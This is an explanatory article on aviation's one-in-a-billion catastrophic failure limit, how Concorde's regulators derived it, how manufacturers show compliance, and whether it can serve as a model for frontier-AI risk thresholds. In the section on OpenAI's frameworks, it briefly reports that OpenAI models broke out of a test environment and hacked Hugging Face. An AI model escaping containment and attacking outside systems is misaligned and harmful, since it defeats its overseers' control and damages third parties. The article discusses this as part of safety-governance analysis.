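# Aviation's one-in-a-billion failure limit as a model for frontier AI

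## The aviation rule and why writers on AI cite it

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that the aircraft's systems are safe enough. The worst failures must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance in the United States interprets as a probability of about one in a billion (10^-9) per hour of flight. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite this number when they discuss how much risk a developer may take with a very capable model. Some propose a similar limit for AI, while others cite the number to show that people take much less care over AI than over aircraft.

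### What a manufacturer has to show

The US rule is section 25.1309(b)(1) of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers transport category airplanes, including airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs in the United States, amended it in August 2024. Under the new text, given in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), each catastrophic failure condition "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure". The older wording, which survives in LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, had no clause on single failures, and its strictest demand applied to conditions that would "prevent the continued safe flight and landing of the airplane". The practical change was smaller than the new wording suggests, because FAA guidance from 1988 already held that, in general, a condition could not be called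 extremely improbable if a single failure could cause it. The amendment also brought the American text close to the European one, so manufacturers selling in both markets face roughly the same standard.

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the rule, defines it as a condition to which one or more failures or errors contribute. For example, a burst hydraulic line and a seized valve are failures that might contribute to the loss of all pitch control, which is a failure condition. The analysis takes account of weather, bird strikes and the phase of flight, but the guidance's definition of outside events excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. This exclusion matters for any comparison with AI, since much of the worry about AI concerns deliberate misuse.

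The ban on single failures applies however unlikely the failure is. Engineers must assume that any one element, component or connection can fail on any flight, and the aircraft must survive it. If a manufacturer cannot show that two failures are independent, they count as one. For example, a second pump on the same power supply is no backup if that supply fails. The FAA allows narrow exceptions, for instance where a theoretical failure is so physically implausible that the agency does not expect it ever to happen. Otherwise, a part that fails once in ten billion hours still does not comply if its failure alone would bring the aircraft down. Engineers' calculations for catastrophic conditions therefore normally cover combinations of failures, using the failure rates of the parts.

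The airframe's structure, jammed flight controls, bursting engine rotors and emergency evacuation equipment fall outside section 25.1309(b) and have their own rules. The FAA excludes evacuation equipment because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the probability. Instead of a probability calculation, the agency requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability.

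### Five classes of severity

The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and ties each class to a permitted frequency.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | Order of 10^-3 or less, but above the order of 10^-5 |
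| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | Order of 10^-5 or less, but above the order of 10^-7 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | Order of 10^-7 or less, but above the order of 10^-9 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | Order of 10^-9 or less |

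Analysts normally calculate the average probability per flight hour by dividing the probability that the condition occurs on a typical flight by the length of that flight in hours. For example, a probability of five in a billion on a five-hour flight is one in a billion per hour. A result below the range for its class also complies.

The frequency terms are defined in words, and those definitions have been part of the regulation since 2024. Engineers expect a probable condition to occur at least once in the life of each aircraft of a type. A remote condition will not happen to every aircraft but may happen several times across a number of them, and an extremely remote one may happen a few times in the life of the whole fleet. Engineers do not expect an extremely improbable condition to occur at all during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type.

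A hypothetical fleet shows how the rule's terms correspond to its probabilities. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A condition with a probability of 10^-5 per hour would occur about 600 times, and one with a probability of 10^-7 about six times. At 10^-9, the expected number is 0.06, or about one occurrence for every seventeen such fleets.

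The top class, "catastrophic," starts at two deaths. The same limit applies to a fault that kills two mechanics on the ground and a fault that destroys an aircraft with 400 people on board. During the rulemaking, Canada's aviation authority asked the FAA to treat any death as catastrophic. The FAA refused because the change would have broken with long-standing practice and with the European definition. It also dropped a note that would have defined the "small number" of deaths in the hazardous class as one, and it still lets manufacturers set that number differently depending on the size of the aircraft and the fleet.

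The lack of higher severity classes in aviation's scale matters more for AI, because people who worry about AI have in mind harms that could run to thousands of deaths or far more. Anyone who wants to copy aviation's limit has to decide, without guidance from that scale, whether a harm a thousand times larger calls for a probability a thousand times smaller.

### The legal status of the number

The only probability in the text of section 25.1309 is 1/1000, not one in a billion. It caps the probability of latent failures (failures that go undetected and trigger no warning when they happen) where one further failure would cause a catastrophe. The FAA had proposed applying a cap of 1/1000 to a much wider set of latent failures. After the avionics maker Garmin and other countries' regulators objected, the FAA moved the wider cap from the rule into guidance.

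The 10^-9 figure also appears in FAA guidance, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis*. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way to comply with a rule. The FAA notes that the circular's contents "do not have the force and effect of law", that manufacturers follow them voluntarily, and that it will consider other ways of showing compliance. The agency first put numbers to the rule's wording in 1982, as aircraft were gaining more systems whose failure could be fatal. It meant the numbers to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it. The one-in-a-billion value dates back further, to the certification of Concorde.

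The limit is also approximate. The circular uses the phrase "on the order of", and for catastrophic conditions the FAA accepts a factor of three, so a calculated 3 × 10^-9 can pass. It may accept a larger factor case by case, because many features of the method influence the result at such low values. Meeting the limit provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance, and a calculation alone is generally not enough.

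### Limits for frontier AI

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, so a model that qualifies one year may not the next. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, list the dangers that concern them: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological weapons, and loss of human control over the systems themselves. They distinguish two kinds of limit that a developer might set.

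A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage. Aviation's figure is a risk threshold because it sets a maximum probability for a defined level of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra safety measures become necessary, such as the ability to give a novice workable instructions for a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but they are only a proxy for risk, because harm also depends on who gets access to the model, what they want, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues noted that developers who set capability thresholds mostly asked whether a model could cause large-scale harm rather than how likely it was to do so.

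At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and xAI, signed up to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Other organisations joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework setting out when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately mitigated them. In the most extreme case, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. Companies could define their thresholds by estimates of risk, by capabilities, by safeguards or by the setting in which people use a model, so none of them had to state a probability.

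When Koessler and colleagues wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks built on capability thresholds rather than limits on the chance of harm. OpenAI still used this approach in the autumn of 2026, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that the company was revising its framework. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Reaching the level triggers stronger safeguards, but the level does not correspond to any stated chance of harm.

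OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Reviewers judge whether the protections, taken together, are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others limit the harm. It no longer relies on isolation alone to contain its most capable models, after some of them broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Using several layers is closer to aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic than to the 10^-9 figure, though an aircraft manufacturer would also have to show that the layers do not share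 a weakness.

### What people borrow from aviation

Much of the discussion about regulating AI like aircraft does not mention the one-in-a-billion limit. On 17 September 2026 Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, Josephine Teo, wrote that AI would in time need arrangements similar to those of civil aviation. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports her argument that passengers trust aircraft enough to board because thousands of standards cover how people build and service them and how they manage airports and airspace. She gave no failure probability. Neither did the specialists in *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, a follow-up in The Straits Times the same month. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation pointed to rigorous testing before deployment and to accident investigations that aim to prevent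 a recurrence rather than assign blame. Alan Tan, a professor of aviation law in Singapore, suggested a treaty and an international agency like the one that sets global aviation rules. He also said nobody disputes that aircraft need rigorous safety, whereas there is little agreement on how much priority safety should have in AI.

Writers cite the number either as a model for limits on AI risk or as evidence of what society tolerates. Koessler and colleagues take the first approach, presenting it as an example of a risk threshold from another industry, alongside the British nuclear limit of one in ten thousand per plant-year for the death of a member of the public. Following this model, a regulator or developer would pick a severity of harm from AI, set a maximum probability for it, and compare estimates of the risk with that limit. Writers who cite the figure as evidence compare it with an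 estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and conclude that no regulator would certify an aircraft with such a high chance of catastrophe.

The figure is of little help as a model for AI rules if nobody can estimate the probability it would limit, so this use depends on whether aviation's methods for estimating such probabilities also work for AI. Contrasting AI with aviation doesn't require those methods, but the two numbers must measure comparable things. A person could therefore reject the figure as a model for AI rules and still find the contrast informative.

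Critics of the comparison raise three objections. The first is that the limit applies per flight hour and to each failure condition separately, so it is not the accepted chance of an aircraft crashing, let alone a limit on the risk from a whole industry. The second is that the figure rests on data about how often components fail, and AI developers have no equivalent data. The third is that the figure is meant to make designers show that catastrophe is practically impossible, not to set a tolerated rate of disaster.

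## Concorde: how one in a billion was calculated

Early airworthiness codes specified what designers had to build rather than how safe the result had to be. *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021), an article for the International Federation of Airworthiness, quotes one rule that required guards on chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam. Such rules worked while aircraft systems were largely independent of each other. Automatic landing, which arrived in the early 1960s, depended on many connected systems, and regulators found these rules too constraining for it. They began to specify a level of safety instead, and left the manufacturer to show by analysis and tests that the design reached it. Concorde's complex systems added to the need for such targets.

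### From accident records to a limit

The FAA sets out the calculation in an appendix to its 2024 circular. In the 1960s British regulators, writing the standard for Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused 10 percent of them. On Concorde, they reasoned, such hazards should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours:

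10^-6 × 0.1 = 10^-7 per flight hour

This limit applied to all the aircraft's catastrophic failure conditions added together. The Concorde standard gave probabilities for the less severe categories but none for an individual catastrophic condition, because of the fail-safe principle, which is also the source of the ban on catastrophic single failures. An allowed probability would have been hard to reconcile with that principle, since a manufacturer might have taken it as permission to keep a fatal weak point that rarely failed.

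The combined limit was hard to use. To show that the total stayed below 10^-7, engineers had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, and during Concorde's certification the regulators recognised that this was onerous and somewhat impractical. When they carried the Concorde rules over into the general British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, they took a shortcut. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than one hundred catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share of the total:

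10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The flight-control team could now check its failure conditions against a fixed limit without waiting for the electrical or hydraulic teams. The drawback was that nobody had to check the total any more. If an aircraft has three hundred catastrophic conditions and each just meets the limit, the total is three times what the regulators intended.

The FAA's account does not explain the choice of one hundred. The European guidance, AMC 25.1309, has the same derivation and states that the number of conditions is "assumed, arbitrarily" to be about one hundred (European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*). An earlier joint European text, *AMJ 25.1309*, had the same phrase. The assumption is not widely known. In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman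 (2024) recalled the number as perhaps ten and doubted that anyone had written it down. With ten conditions, the same reasoning would have produced a limit of 10^-8.

The starting figures are also uncertain. Vincent puts the rate of accidents from all causes in the 1970s at roughly four per million hours, so the systems' 10 percent share was four per ten million. He says the regulators wanted a improvement and chose one per ten million, a fourfold reduction. EASA says only that new designs should do no worse than the existing record for systems. The two accounts may be counting different things, since Vincent refers to accidents and the regulators to severe or serious ones. If the regulators had used his figures and asked only for no deterioration, the limit would have been 4 × 10^-9. All the inputs were round estimates, so the result is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

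### The FAA circulars of 1982, 1988 and 2024

The FAA adopted the British numbers in 1982. It had changed its rule in 1970 to make manufacturers consider several faults at once. By the 1980s, some systems had become too complex for engineers to judge the effects of failure from conventional analysis, tests and past experience alone. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) describes extremely improbable events as so unlikely that "they need not be considered to ever occur", unless engineering judgement requires considering them. The agency put their probability on the order of 10^-9 or less. It described the numerical ranges as goals and treated them as overlapping because probability estimates are inexact. It also warned that the terms apply to failure conditions and do not define how reliable a particular component or system has to be.

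The 1988 circular kept the number but introduced the definition used today, which refers to the operational life of all aircraft of one type. This tied the phrase to an amount of flying, which the 1982 wording had not done. The FAA also acknowledged that component failure data are not precise enough to estimate such probabilities accurately, and gave this as a reason for using "on the order of".

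In 2024 the agency added the hazardous class, which Europe had kept from the British requirements, and again left 10^-9 unchanged. It kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under them, using fail-safe techniques and engineering judgement as well as the arithmetic, have proved acceptably safe in service. It did not defend 10^-9 by revisiting the assumptions behind it. The service record is a better argument than the derivation, but it supports the whole method and does not show that a limit of 10^-9 would have worked on its own.

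Vincent reported in 2021 that EASA planned to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas. These are much smaller than Concorde, and nothing in the original reasoning suggests that they too would have about one hundred ways to fail catastrophically.

### What the limit leaves out

The derivation reduces the accident rate in two steps to reach 10^-9. The first step removes the 90 percent of severe accidents that the British regulators did not attribute to systems. The limit therefore excludes the structure and the aircraft's natural behaviour in a stall, although it covers the system that warns the pilots of one. It also mostly excludes pilots' mistakes. EASA notes that accident analyses have found crew performance and error to be significant factors in a majority of airliner accidents. However, the FAA considered it infeasible in 1988 to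 calculate the probability of crew errors, and EASA takes the same view in most cases.

The second cut divides the remaining rate by one hundred. The British regulators' starting rate for severe accidents from all causes was therefore a thousand times the limit for one failure condition, and their target for all systems together was a hundred times that limit. The FAA says its own probability values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

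### A fleet at the limit

EASA defines average probability per flight hour as the number of times engineers predict a condition will occur over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the hours those aircraft will fly. Multiplying the probability by those hours gives the predicted number of occurrences, so the limit is simple to convert into a number of accidents.

The following is arithmetic for an invented fleet. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years:

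1,000 × 3,000 × 30 = 90 million flight hours

One catastrophic condition exactly at the limit gives 90 million × 10^-9 = 0.09 expected occurrences, or about a 9 percent chance of happening at least once before the last aircraft retires. One hundred such conditions give nine expected occurrences. If the conditions are independent, the chance that none occurs during the fleet's life is about one in eight thousand.

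This is consistent with the verbal definition, which says that nobody expects an extremely improbable condition to occur in the life of the aircraft type. The definition applies to each condition separately. An engineer can reasonably say that any one of the hundred will probably never happen, but if all hundred exist and each is as likely as the limit allows, an airline that buys the aircraft should expect several of them.

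In practice neither assumption is likely to hold. The limit is a maximum, and a design that has to survive any single failure may be far below it. There may also be fewer than one hundred conditions. Vincent writes that only a few conditions can be catastrophic at the level of the whole aircraft, such as an unrecoverable loss of control, or the loss of all cockpit displays when the pilots are flying on instruments. Nine accidents is therefore the number allowed for such a fleet under these assumptions, not a forecast.

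Even for a single condition, how well the number matches the words depends on the size of the fleet. Koopman points out that a popular type may now have many more aircraft than when the FAA wrote its 1988 circular, with each flying more hours over more years and carrying more equipment that can fail catastrophically. If the aim is never to see a catastrophic failure on any aircraft of a type, he thinks the limit might easily be 10 to 100 times too permissive. In the invented fleet, cutting the expected number of failures for all hundred conditions from nine to 0.09 would require a limit of 10^-11 for each condition, which is 100 times stricter and matches the upper end of his range.

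The message that prompted Koopman's reply had applied the limit to all airliners together. At 10 to 15 flying hours a day for each aircraft, a rate of 10^-9 came to one catastrophic accident every six to ten years, which another member of the list did not consider extremely improbable. Koopman answered that the definition covers only one type of aircraft. The FAA's position differs slightly from both. Its stated objective is for the condition not to occur on any airliner the standard covers, but it certifies one type at a time, so in practice a manufacturer answers only for its own type. The agency also gives the words "extremely improbable" priority over the number, so a calculated 10^-9 is not enough if experience indicates that a failure condition can occur.

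### How often airliners crash

Accident statistics are usually per flight, but the limit is per hour, so comparing them requires an assumed flight length. The calculations below assume 2.5 hours.

The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 2025 on 38.7 million flights, eight of them fatal. Its average for 2021 to 2025 was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, or about 7 × 10^-8 per flight hour. The hourly rate would be 9 × 10^-8 if flights averaged two hours and 6 × 10^-8 if they averaged three, but neither would change the argument.

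*International Civil Aviation Organization analysis reveals major priorities for air transport safety* (2026), from the United Nations aviation agency (ICAO), covers only scheduled commercial flights, whereas IATA also includes charter and repositioning flights. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ICAO's rate for 2025 was 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures, down from 0.27 in 2024. Such figures depend on a handful of accidents. Deaths rose from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025, and 260 of the 2025 deaths came from the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad.

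| Rate | Per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Limit for one catastrophic failure condition | 1 × 10^-9 |
| British target for all aircraft systems together | 1 × 10^-7 |
| British estimate of severe accidents from all causes, 1960s | 1 × 10^-6 |
| Fatal accidents from all causes, 2021–2025 (IATA, at 2.5 hours a flight) | about 7 × 10^-8 |
| Fatal accidents from all causes, 2025 (ICAO, at 2.5 hours a flight) | about 4 × 10^-8 |

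The categories do not match exactly. A fatal accident requires only one death, while a catastrophic failure condition requires two, and the British regulators' "severe" accidents may not all have been fatal. But these differences are too small to explain the gaps. On IATA's five-year average, airliners have fatal accidents at about seventy times the rate that the limit allows for one failure condition. One in a billion is therefore far too low as the chance of a crash per hour, and the actual rate would be a better comparison for an estimate of the total risk from AI.

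The same statistics show that aircraft systems do much better than the limit requires. At 2.5 hours a flight, the world's airliners flew about 97 million hours in 2025, slightly more than the invented fleet flies in thirty years. If every aircraft had one hundred failure conditions, each occurring at the limit, system failures alone would have caused nearly ten catastrophic accidents that year. IATA counted eight fatal accidents from all causes, including one in which the crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. If system failures still caused 10 percent of fatal accidents, an assumption carried over from the old British estimate, their combined rate would be about 7 × 10^-9 per hour, equivalent to seven conditions at the limit.

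Flying has also become safer without a stricter limit. IATA's five-year average was one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights for 2012 to 2016, and is now one per 5.6 million. Over the decade between those averages, the limit for a catastrophic failure condition stayed at 10^-9, where the British had set it.

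## A flight-control failure: how a manufacturer shows it is extremely improbable

A manufacturer has to show that a design meets the limit before the aircraft carries any passengers, so it cannot wait for accident statistics. The FAA's 2024 circular describes the steps that manufacturers typically follow instead. The example below applies them to one failure condition, loss of pitch control, on an invented airliner. Pilots raise and lower the nose mainly with the elevators, which are hinged surfaces on the tail. This airliner has two electronic control channels, either of which can move the elevators on its own.

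### Identifying and classifying the failure

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list the functions that the aircraft and its systems perform, then ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. For pitch control, the failures would include losing the elevators completely and the elevators moving without a command. The FAA wants this done early in the project, and the assessment of the whole aircraft does not depend on how its systems work. Engineers also consider what would happen if several functions failed together. Losing the elevators might be survivable if the pilots could still adjust the angle of the tailplane, but not if the same fault disabled both.

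Engineers then judge how severe each condition would be for the aircraft, the crew, the passengers and people nearby. Bad weather or a long diversion can make a condition worse. Another system that does the same job, or a pilot who recognises the fault and responds in time, can make it milder, though assumptions about pilots' responses can be badly wrong, as they later proved to be for the Boeing 737 MAX. Where the effects are hard to predict, engineers may need simulator or flight tests. Losing all pitch control would prevent the invented airliner from flying on and landing safely, so the condition is catastrophic.

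Neither step involves a probability. The FAA calls this part of the work "necessarily qualitative" and relies on experienced engineers to make the list complete. If they overlook a catastrophic condition, nobody calculates its probability, and the calculations for the other conditions will not reveal the omission.

### The single-failure test

Engineers next check whether any single failure could disable both channels. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they take each component, ask how it might fail and trace the effects up through the system. The analysis typically covers only the main ways a component fails, so it can miss obscure ones. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit that prevents a monitor from detecting a fault. An exhaustive analysis of every part is not feasible for equipment built from modern microchips, so engineers analyse such equipment by function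 instead. To compensate, they can assume that every failure of a unit has the effect they are worried about.

If the manufacturer finds a single failure that would be catastrophic, it normally has to change the design. The FAA lists eleven techniques for applying this fail-safe principle, including backup systems, physical separation, warnings to the crew, parts that mechanics can check, limits on the damage a failure can do, and safety margins for conditions nobody foresaw. One technique is seldom enough. A second elevator channel, for example, is much less useful if a fire beside the first can destroy it, or if it can stop working without anyone noticing.

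Some manufacturers have tried to bring probability into this test. During the 2024 rulemaking, Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's aviation authority commented on a related rule for systems whose failure changes the loads on the aircraft's structure. They wanted the rule to exclude single failures that a manufacturer could show to be extremely improbable. Boeing agreed with the FAA that it should cover all single failures, however unlikely. The FAA rejected the exclusion, saying it would reduce safety.

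The FAA is similarly strict about jams. A separate rule applies if something blocks an elevator, and the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft can still land with the elevator stuck. DeHavilland asked whether it could take account of how briefly an aircraft is exposed to certain jams during takeoff. The FAA answered that manufacturers cannot rely on short exposure or low probability for jams under this rule. The agency had proposed an exception for jams just before touchdown if the manufacturer showed that they were extremely improbable. In the final rule, it dropped that condition and instead asked manufacturers to minimise the risk as far as is practical.

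### The fault tree

Once no single failure can cause the loss of pitch control, only combinations of failures can. Engineers set these out in a fault tree, a diagram with the failure condition at the top and the failures that could produce it underneath. When several independent failures must all happen, engineers multiply their probabilities. When any one of several combinations would be enough, they add the probabilities of the combinations, which is accurate when those probabilities are small.

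The failure rates should come from service experience, where available, with the same or similar components in a similar environment. The FAA asks for the rate in the middle of a component's life, after early defects have shown up and before it begins to wear out. If a component wears out within the life of the aircraft, the manufacturer may have to set a time for replacing it.

Suppose that each elevator channel fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, that both work at takeoff, and that the flight lasts one hour. The probability of losing both is:

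10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10

This is a tenth of the limit, although each channel alone fails ten thousand times as often as the catastrophe is allowed to happen. Aircraft reach such low probabilities mainly by combining parts of ordinary reliability.

### From one flight to a flight hour

The limit is an average per flight hour, so the manufacturer also has to estimate the length and profile of an average flight. If the probability of the failure condition varies between flights, engineers average it over many flights, then divide by the average flight length.

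With the same parts, a longer flight raises the hourly probability that both elevator channels fail, because the second channel has more time to fail after the first. On a ten-hour flight, each channel has a probability of failing of about 10^-4, so the probability that both fail is 10^-8. Dividing by ten hours gives 10^-9 per hour, which is ten times the figure for the one-hour flight and exactly at the limit.

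A risk that exists only during one phase of flight is harder to express per hour. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, an article on an unsigned website, compares a system that has a steady risk of 10^-9 per hour with one that has a risk of 2 × 10^-8 per hour for the first 30 minutes and none afterwards. The second system's risk per flight is always 10^-8. On ten-hour flights the two systems have the same average hourly risk. On two-hour flights the second system's average is five times the first's, because the aircraft takes off five times as often per hour flown.

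The FAA does not allow manufacturers to average such a risk over the whole flight. They have to calculate the probability per flight and divide it by one hour, however long the flight is. Applied to the same two systems, the methods give these results:

| System and method | Ten-hour flights | Two-hour flights |
|---|---|---|
| Steady risk, averaged over the flight | 10^-9 | 10^-9 |
| Risk in first 30 minutes, averaged over the flight | 10^-9 | 5 × 10^-9 |
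| Risk in first 30 minutes, divided by one hour | 10^-8 | 10^-8 |

MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* criticises the FAA's method and notes that it differs from the European one. It argues that dividing by flight length is meant to hold short-haul and long-haul aircraft to the same standard of deaths per passenger-mile, and that it doesn't matter when during the flight the danger arises. This is a fair argument if the aim is to limit deaths for a given amount of travel, but the FAA's method makes more sense if the aim is to limit the danger of each takeoff, which a long, safe cruise doesn't reduce. On ten-hour flights the two methods' results differ by a factor of ten, so the choice between them can decide whether a design passes.

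### Failures that nobody has noticed

The calculation for the two channels assumed that both were working at takeoff. But if the second channel is a standby and nothing warns the crew or the mechanics when it fails, it might have been broken for weeks by the time the first channel fails.

The FAA gives a simple example of a catastrophe that takes two failures, one of them latent. If the probability that the latent failure is present is 1/1000, the other failure may occur at a rate of about 10^-6 per hour:

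10^-3 × 10^-6 = 10^-9 per flight hour

If the other failure occurs at 10^-5 per hour, the probability that the latent one is present has to be ten times lower, at 1/10,000.

Maintenance is one way to keep it that low. For small probabilities, the chance that a latent failure is present at the end of an inspection interval is roughly its failure rate multiplied by the interval. If a standby channel fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, the chance that it has failed is about 1/1000 after 100 hours and 1/10,000 after ten. MathPages gives the example of a latent failure that occurs seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics check for it every ten flights, the fleet makes about 70 flights on which one more failure would be catastrophic. If they check every 10,000 flights, it makes about 70,000 such flights, even though the failure rate is the same.

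Before the 2024 amendment, inspections for such failures were industry practice, but the regulation did not require them. Manufacturers must now include the necessary inspections among the aircraft's mandatory maintenance tasks. The FAA still prefers designs that do not depend on them. A manufacturer should first try to eliminate the latent failure, for instance with a monitor that warns the crew. It should then try to shorten the time the failure can go unnoticed, for instance with an automatic test when the system powers up. If two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must also show that adding further protection is impractical.

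A longer example in the circular describes a design that meets the 10^-9 limit but still does not comply. Its fault tree has seven combinations of failures and assumes a flight of two and a half hours. The seven probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight, or 9 × 10^-10 per hour, but three of the combinations break the rules on latent failures. In one, the probability that the latent failure is present is 4/1000, four times the cap. In the other two, the further failures that would cause the catastrophe are too frequent once the latent failure is present. The FAA wants their combined rate to be no more than about 10^-5 per hour, so that an aircraft with a latent failure still has some protection.

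The circular's formula for latent failures also contains a mistake. As MathPages points out, it divides the probability for one unspecified flight by the total number of flights, but an average requires first adding up the probabilities for all the flights. The accompanying text still describes the correct procedure. Because the circular is not binding, a manufacturer can propose the European formula instead.

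### One event that disables both channels

Multiplying 10^-5 by 10^-5 is valid only if the failure of one elevator channel has no connection with the failure of the other. Suppose that one channel failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both, such as fluid leaking onto the electronics or the same manufacturing defect in each. The probability of losing both to a shared cause is then:

10^-5 × 10^-3 = 10^-8 per flight hour

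This is a hundred times the result for independent channels on a one-hour flight, and ten times the limit. Only one failure in a thousand affects both channels, but such failures account for almost all the risk of losing both.

If better components made each channel fail a tenth as often, independent double failures would become a hundred times rarer, but those from a shared cause would become only ten times rarer. A third channel would not help if the same event disabled it too. The design would fail the single-failure test regardless of the calculated probability, because the FAA counts failures with a common cause as one failure.

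Engineers search for common causes in three ways. They examine each zone of the aircraft to see whether a failure in one piece of equipment could damage its neighbours. They trace everything that an event outside the system, such as fire, lightning, a burst tyre or a bird strike, could affect at once. They also look for errors that could affect both channels, such as those in specification, design, manufacturing or maintenance. If both channels run the same software, one design error can make both fail, and engineers have no failure rate for that error to put into the fault tree.

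Downer, who studies the risks of complex technologies, argues in *When Failure is an Option* (2009) that regulators' reasoning about redundancy imperfectly predicts how it works in practice. In June 1982, for example, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Java, though the crew restarted engines and landed. An analyst who had multiplied four separate failure rates would have put the probability of losing all four engines at practically zero.

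A manufacturer has to show that two channels are independent enough mainly by examining the design, because counting failures in service would take too long. To keep shared causes within the limit, no more than one channel failure in 10,000 may disable both channels. If each channel fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, it takes a billion channel-hours to accumulate 10,000 failures. If every airliner in the world had two such channels, that would be about five years of flying at the 2025 rate, and a design exactly at the limit would be expected to have only one shared failure in that time.

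### The objection from component data

The aviation calculation needs a list of parts, measured failure rates, and evidence that the parts fail independently. If a developer has none of these for a frontier model, nobody can check whether the model meets a limit of one in a billion.

This objection is right that the probability of a fatal combination of failures can't be calculated without failure rates, though a fault tree can still show which combinations are fatal. But aviation's data are less good than the objection implies. In 2024 the FAA repeated its earlier warning that failure rates are "not typically precise enough to enable accurate estimates" of these probabilities, and it asks manufacturers to allow for the uncertainty conservatively.

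The uncertainty can be large even for common events. The FAA publishes standard probabilities for weather and other operating conditions, which manufacturers may use without further justification. It lists two values for the probability that an aircraft will get slow enough during a flight to need a stall warning. One, based on in-service observation, is 1 in 100 flights. The other, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, is 4 in a million. The first may be deliberately cautious, but the two differ by a factor of 2,500, even though airlines have decades of experience with such events. For new systems that lack adequate data, the FAA asks for extra caution in the analysis or the design. The manufacturer can later use service data to relax some of the resulting restrictions, for instance by lengthening the interval between checks.

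Important parts of the assessment also do not depend on failure rates. Engineers use judgement to identify the hazards, and they apply the single-failure test regardless of how likely the failure is. Without estimating any probability, an AI developer could list the catastrophic outcomes, assume that each safeguard fails in turn, and check what would still prevent the outcome. The lack of component data is a good reason not to demand a calculated 10^-9 from AI developers, but it is not a reason to exempt them from this analysis.

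### The objection that the aim is practical impossibility

Another objection is that the figure is only a measure of how confident designers should be that the catastrophe will not happen, not a tolerated rate of disaster.

The FAA's guidance supports much of this. The agency wants "convincing evidence" that nobody should expect the condition to occur in service, and a calculation alone generally does not provide that evidence. It also forbids manufacturers to use probability to argue that a particular single failure need not be considered. The test is instead whether any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure would not occur.

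A manufacturer cannot satisfy the ban on single failures by calculating a probability of 10^-9, and it does not always need a calculation to show that a condition is extremely improbable. For a simple and conventional installation, the FAA may instead accept the judgement of experienced engineers, based on the amount of redundancy, how well the channels are separated, and the reliability record of the technology.

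A new and complex flight-control system is unlikely to qualify for this treatment. The FAA expects a detailed safety analysis, usually with both a calculation and engineering judgement. If the calculation gave 10^-7, the manufacturer would have trouble persuading the agency that the condition was extremely improbable, however confident its engineers were. So for the systems most like frontier AI in their novelty, the manufacturer in practice has to meet the numerical limit as well as pass the single-failure test.

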